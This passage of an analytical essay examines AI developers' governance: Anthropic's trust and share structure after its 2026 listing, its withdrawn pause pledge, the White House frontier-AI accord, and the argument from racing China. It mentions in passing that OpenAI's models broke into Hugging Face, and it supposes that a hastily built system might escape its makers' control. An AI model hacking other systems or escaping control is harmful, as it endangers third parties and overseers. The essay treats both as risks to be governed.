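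The committee does have two advantages over the board of 2023. A delay of a few weeks threatens nobody's job and has little effect on the value of anyone's shares, so employees have less reason to resist it than they had to resist the loss of their chief executive. The committee also has a potential ally outside the company, because California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to court. In 2023 no official was publicly committed to defending the board's decision.

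The two delays don't show what would happen if the committee blocked a product worth billions of dollars, perhaps just before OpenAI went public. Its members would know that Toner and McCauley lost their seats after using a power that everyone agreed they had. The committee's decision would be more likely to stand if OpenAI had published in advance the test results that would stop a release, since employees and investors could see the reason for the decision without having to trust the people who made it.

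## Anthropic's trust and the AI companies' voluntary commitments

Promising in advance to stop a release under stated conditions is a form of self-binding, and Anthropic has relied on self-binding more than most companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They gave an outside trust the power to choose directors, and in 2023 they promised to pause development if their safety measures fell behind. In September 2026 Anthropic and five other companies made further promises at the White House. The trust still chooses most of Anthropic's directors, but the company has withdrawn its firm promise to pause, and nobody can punish a company for breaking the White House promises.

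### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic, like OpenAI's commercial business, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold them to this duty. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

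*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

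| Who | Power after the share sale |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders | Hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9 per cent |
| Employees | Vote on a few matters through a special class of shares |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Have no general vote |

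The co-founders hold their 50.1 per cent through a single share that belongs to a company they own together. Unless most of them agree how to use it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take it over, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

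### What depends on character

Anthropic's trust guards against financial pressure better than OpenAI's arrangement does. Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic but cannot vote out a cautious director. The trustees lose nothing if Anthropic's share price falls, whereas OpenAI's foundation would lose billions if OpenAI's fell.

The founders still have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the financial motive, but they keep all their votes, so it does little to reduce the appeal of status or power. The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but founders are poor judges of their own suitability, as OpenAI's founders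 showed in 2017 when each side thought the other wanted too much control.

Trustees pick their own successors, so neither investors nor founders can simply replace them. But a group that chooses its own members can keep the same blind spots for decades. A trustee who often disagrees is also easy to drop, because his colleagues decide each year whether he stays. Central bank governors in developing countries had longer legal terms, and their positions were still insecure.

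The company has some influence over these appointments too. Anthropic says existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with" the company. The board committee that receives notice of appointments includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but exempt a company that one shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

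The founders also helped choose the first trustees. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance, not AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI research, so they depend on specialists to tell them when a model is dangerous. Most of those specialists work for the company.

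The trust's majority on the board is also narrow. loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. The trustees had given up their majority by failing to fill the seat.

Even with every seat filled, the trust's four directors must all vote together if the other three oppose them. Suppose that each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting an expensive delay and that they decide independently. The chance that all four hold firm is

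0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The trustees could remove a director who gave way, but perhaps not before the company released the model. A delay is more likely if one of the other three directors might support it.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers wanted it to be accountable. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), their account in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a "failsafe" by which a supermajority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. In June 2026, before the share sale, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust altogether.

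Since the share sale, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing. Some check on the trust is reasonable, since the trustees are unelected and could make a serious mistake. But OpenAI employees who owned shares reversed a board decision in 2023 even without a vote on it, and Anthropic's employees have a formal role in overruling the trust. If the trust blocked a very profitable model, it would therefore need the founders or much of the staff to accept its reasons.

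Much about the trust was secret until late in 2026. In early October Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a related voting agreement that might limit the trustees' choice of directors. On 22 October a *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called the trust opaque. The filing four days later explained the voting system in detail, but Frazier told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic has also not described any occasion on which the trust overruled the company's managers, so its power is untested as far as the public knows.

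### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set the precautions each level required. Under the policy, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its ability to take those precautions. The policy allowed a major exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, and only after the company consulted governments.

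The policy changed what Anthropic did, though it led to no announced pause. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards of the next level. The week before, it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote the rules and judged its own compliance, so it could relax a requirement instead of pausing.

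On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer committed it to stopping alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests had been less conclusive about danger than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

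In place of the old promise, Anthropic said it would publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. It would also delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition will rarely hold when several companies are nearly level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article on what could make Anthropic stop, calls the scaling policy "the mast it untied". The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He ordered the crew to ignore him if he asked for release, but Anthropic had no one to hold it to its promise in this way.

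California law fills only part of the gap. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They can change the framework if they publish the change and their reasons. A firm promise is therefore riskier to keep in the framework but still easy to withdraw, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. There is no evidence that this motivated Anthropic.

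The October filing suggests that Anthropic will not return to its old promise. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. OpenAI has similarly said in its framework since April 2025 that it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

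### When stopping alone helps

Anthropic's reasoning can be correct under some assumptions. Suppose that five companies are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful system. If the most careful company gets there first, the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent, and if any other does, it is 20 per cent. The overall chance is

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.18

If the careful company drops out, one of the others will be first and the chance rises to 20 per cent, so its pause makes the world slightly more dangerous. A lone pause also leaves the unilateralist's curse in place, since the most optimistic developer can still go ahead.

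But the careful company's presence may make its rivals hurry. If competition from it adds *x* to the chance of a disaster at each rival, staying in the race is safer only if

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (0.20 + *x*) < 0.20

This holds when *x* is below 0.025. So if competition raises the rivals' risk from 20 per cent to more than 22.5 per cent, the careful company would do more good by leaving. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the company estimating them has a lot to gain from concluding that it should stay. The company also has to be right that it is more careful than the others. OpenAI's founders believed something similar when they set out to build AGI before Google.

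A company that paused alone could also signal danger to governments, because giving up billions of dollars in sales over a test result would be stronger evidence than essays by its chief executive. Anthropic could instead promise to pause if specific rivals did too, and say what evidence it would accept that they had paused. It would lose little if they refused. But competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so a government would probably have to arrange the deal or permit it.

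Anthropic has also signed contracts that would make a long pause in training harder. Zinner reports that the company has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The $117 billion it kept from the share sale would cover payments at that rate for about 20 months, and it could keep selling existing models while it paused training, so it could afford a short pause. After a long one, it would be paying for computers it had planned to use for models it hadn't built.

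### The White House accord

If no company will stop alone, the obvious remedy is for them all to accept the same limits. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the largest American AI companies, some ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each signatory agreed to

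- adopt controls to monitor its models' abilities and stop them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the power to oversee those controls
- hire an independent auditor
- have an independent committee of its board review the results

The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the White House published some on 3 December. The companies are to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards in place and "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

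The accord has no penalty for violations and no agency to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He also said it was "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, though courts usually enforce constitutions.

Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Voluntary rules have become law before. Anthropic and others began publishing safety policies voluntarily in 2023, and two years later California made such policies compulsory for large developers.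 The companies could hardly call the idea unworkable when they were already doing it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, although Duball writes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

Nuclear power is the best example of self-regulation that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the institute graded the plants and revealed the grades at a private meeting of chief executives. A low grade embarrassed an executive in front of the people whose respect he most wanted, so the system used concern for status to improve safety. The system also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory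 Commission, which could shut down a plant whose owner ignored the institute.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care, which for years had no outside inspection or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Some members may have joined because it improved their reputation without requiring much change. The AI accord is closer to this model, though its auditors are an improvement.

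The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, but how much those auditors help will depend on who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants that were legally required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

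An internal team can also fail. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored security concerns that its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies will reduce the risks. The accord could delay these changes if Congress treats it as a solution. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, has already said that technical progress and a lack of consensus have made an earlier congressional report on AI law obsolete.

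The accord would be much stronger if a public body assigned the auditors and published their main findings. Neither change would require agreement on how dangerous AI is, and together they would let outsiders see which companies were keeping their commitments.

### The argument from competition with China

The most common objection to binding limits is that they would let China overtake the United States. After the White House meeting, Dario Amodei said the companies must work together so that "we can win (the AI race) and win safely". People may make this argument because they fear attack, want the United States to rank first, or believe that any Chinese gain is an American loss. These motives are easy to confuse because all three lead people to favor speed.

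Fear of attack can produce a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. A government could also hide a training run in an ordinary data centre more easily than it could hide a missile field. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead might become permanent.

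This fear has some historical support. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but required no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States, which had already given up its own programme, could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, but a country that stopped developing AI might have no such substitute.

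The strongest reply is that governments often misjudge the race they think they are in. In the late 1950s many American politicians, including Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the true number was probably about four. Fear of the supposed gap had led the United States to build more missiles, and it kept building anyway. This left the Soviet Union behind, and Khrushchev's wish to catch up was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

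A simple game helps separate security from status. Two governments can each race or show restraint. The scores below run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for a government that wants to be safe. The last column is for a government that only wants to be ahead, and shows that government's score minus its rival's.

| Outcome | Wants to be safe | Wants to be ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 0 |
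| It races and the rival does not | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| The rival races and it does not | 1 | −2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival shows restraint, a government that wants to be safe should do so too when

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above one half. Inspections can therefore end the race by making the rival's restraint more believable. For the government that wants to be ahead, racing is better by 2 points whatever the rival does. Zero-sum thinking has the same effect, because it leads people to consider only the last column of the table, even when an accident would hurt both countries.

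The case for racing is strongest if being first would bring lasting dominance. Suppose this raises the score for racing against a restrained rival from 3 to 5. Even a government that only wants to be safe then does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. The case therefore depends largely on whether the winner would stay in control of what it had built. If a system built in a hurry might escape its makers' control, the benefit of winning shrinks and could disappear.

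Competition with China is also a weaker argument against some limits than others. Chinese developers trail the leading American ones by some months. If the gap were six months, American companies could stop for two and still be four months ahead, so the gap limits how long they can safely pause but does not rule out a pause. Independent audits would take less time than that. Better security would help the United States stay ahead of China, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of years of work.

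Most of the pressure on an American AI company comes from other American companies. Anthropic says it will lose to rivals unless it builds self-improving AI, and its nearest rival, OpenAI, is also based in San Francisco. A federal law could slow both companies without China's agreement, as long as it preserved enough of the American lead over China.

Since 2023 China's government has required security assessments of many AI services before the public can use them, so it is willing to delay its own companies. But those rules are largely meant to control the information people get from the services, so they are weak evidence of whether China would limit a military system. American officials could learn more by proposing a narrow agreement with inspections, perhaps on large computing sites. A refusal would strengthen the case that the danger from China is real. If China accepted and Washington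 still wanted to race, fear of attack would no longer be a good explanation for racing.
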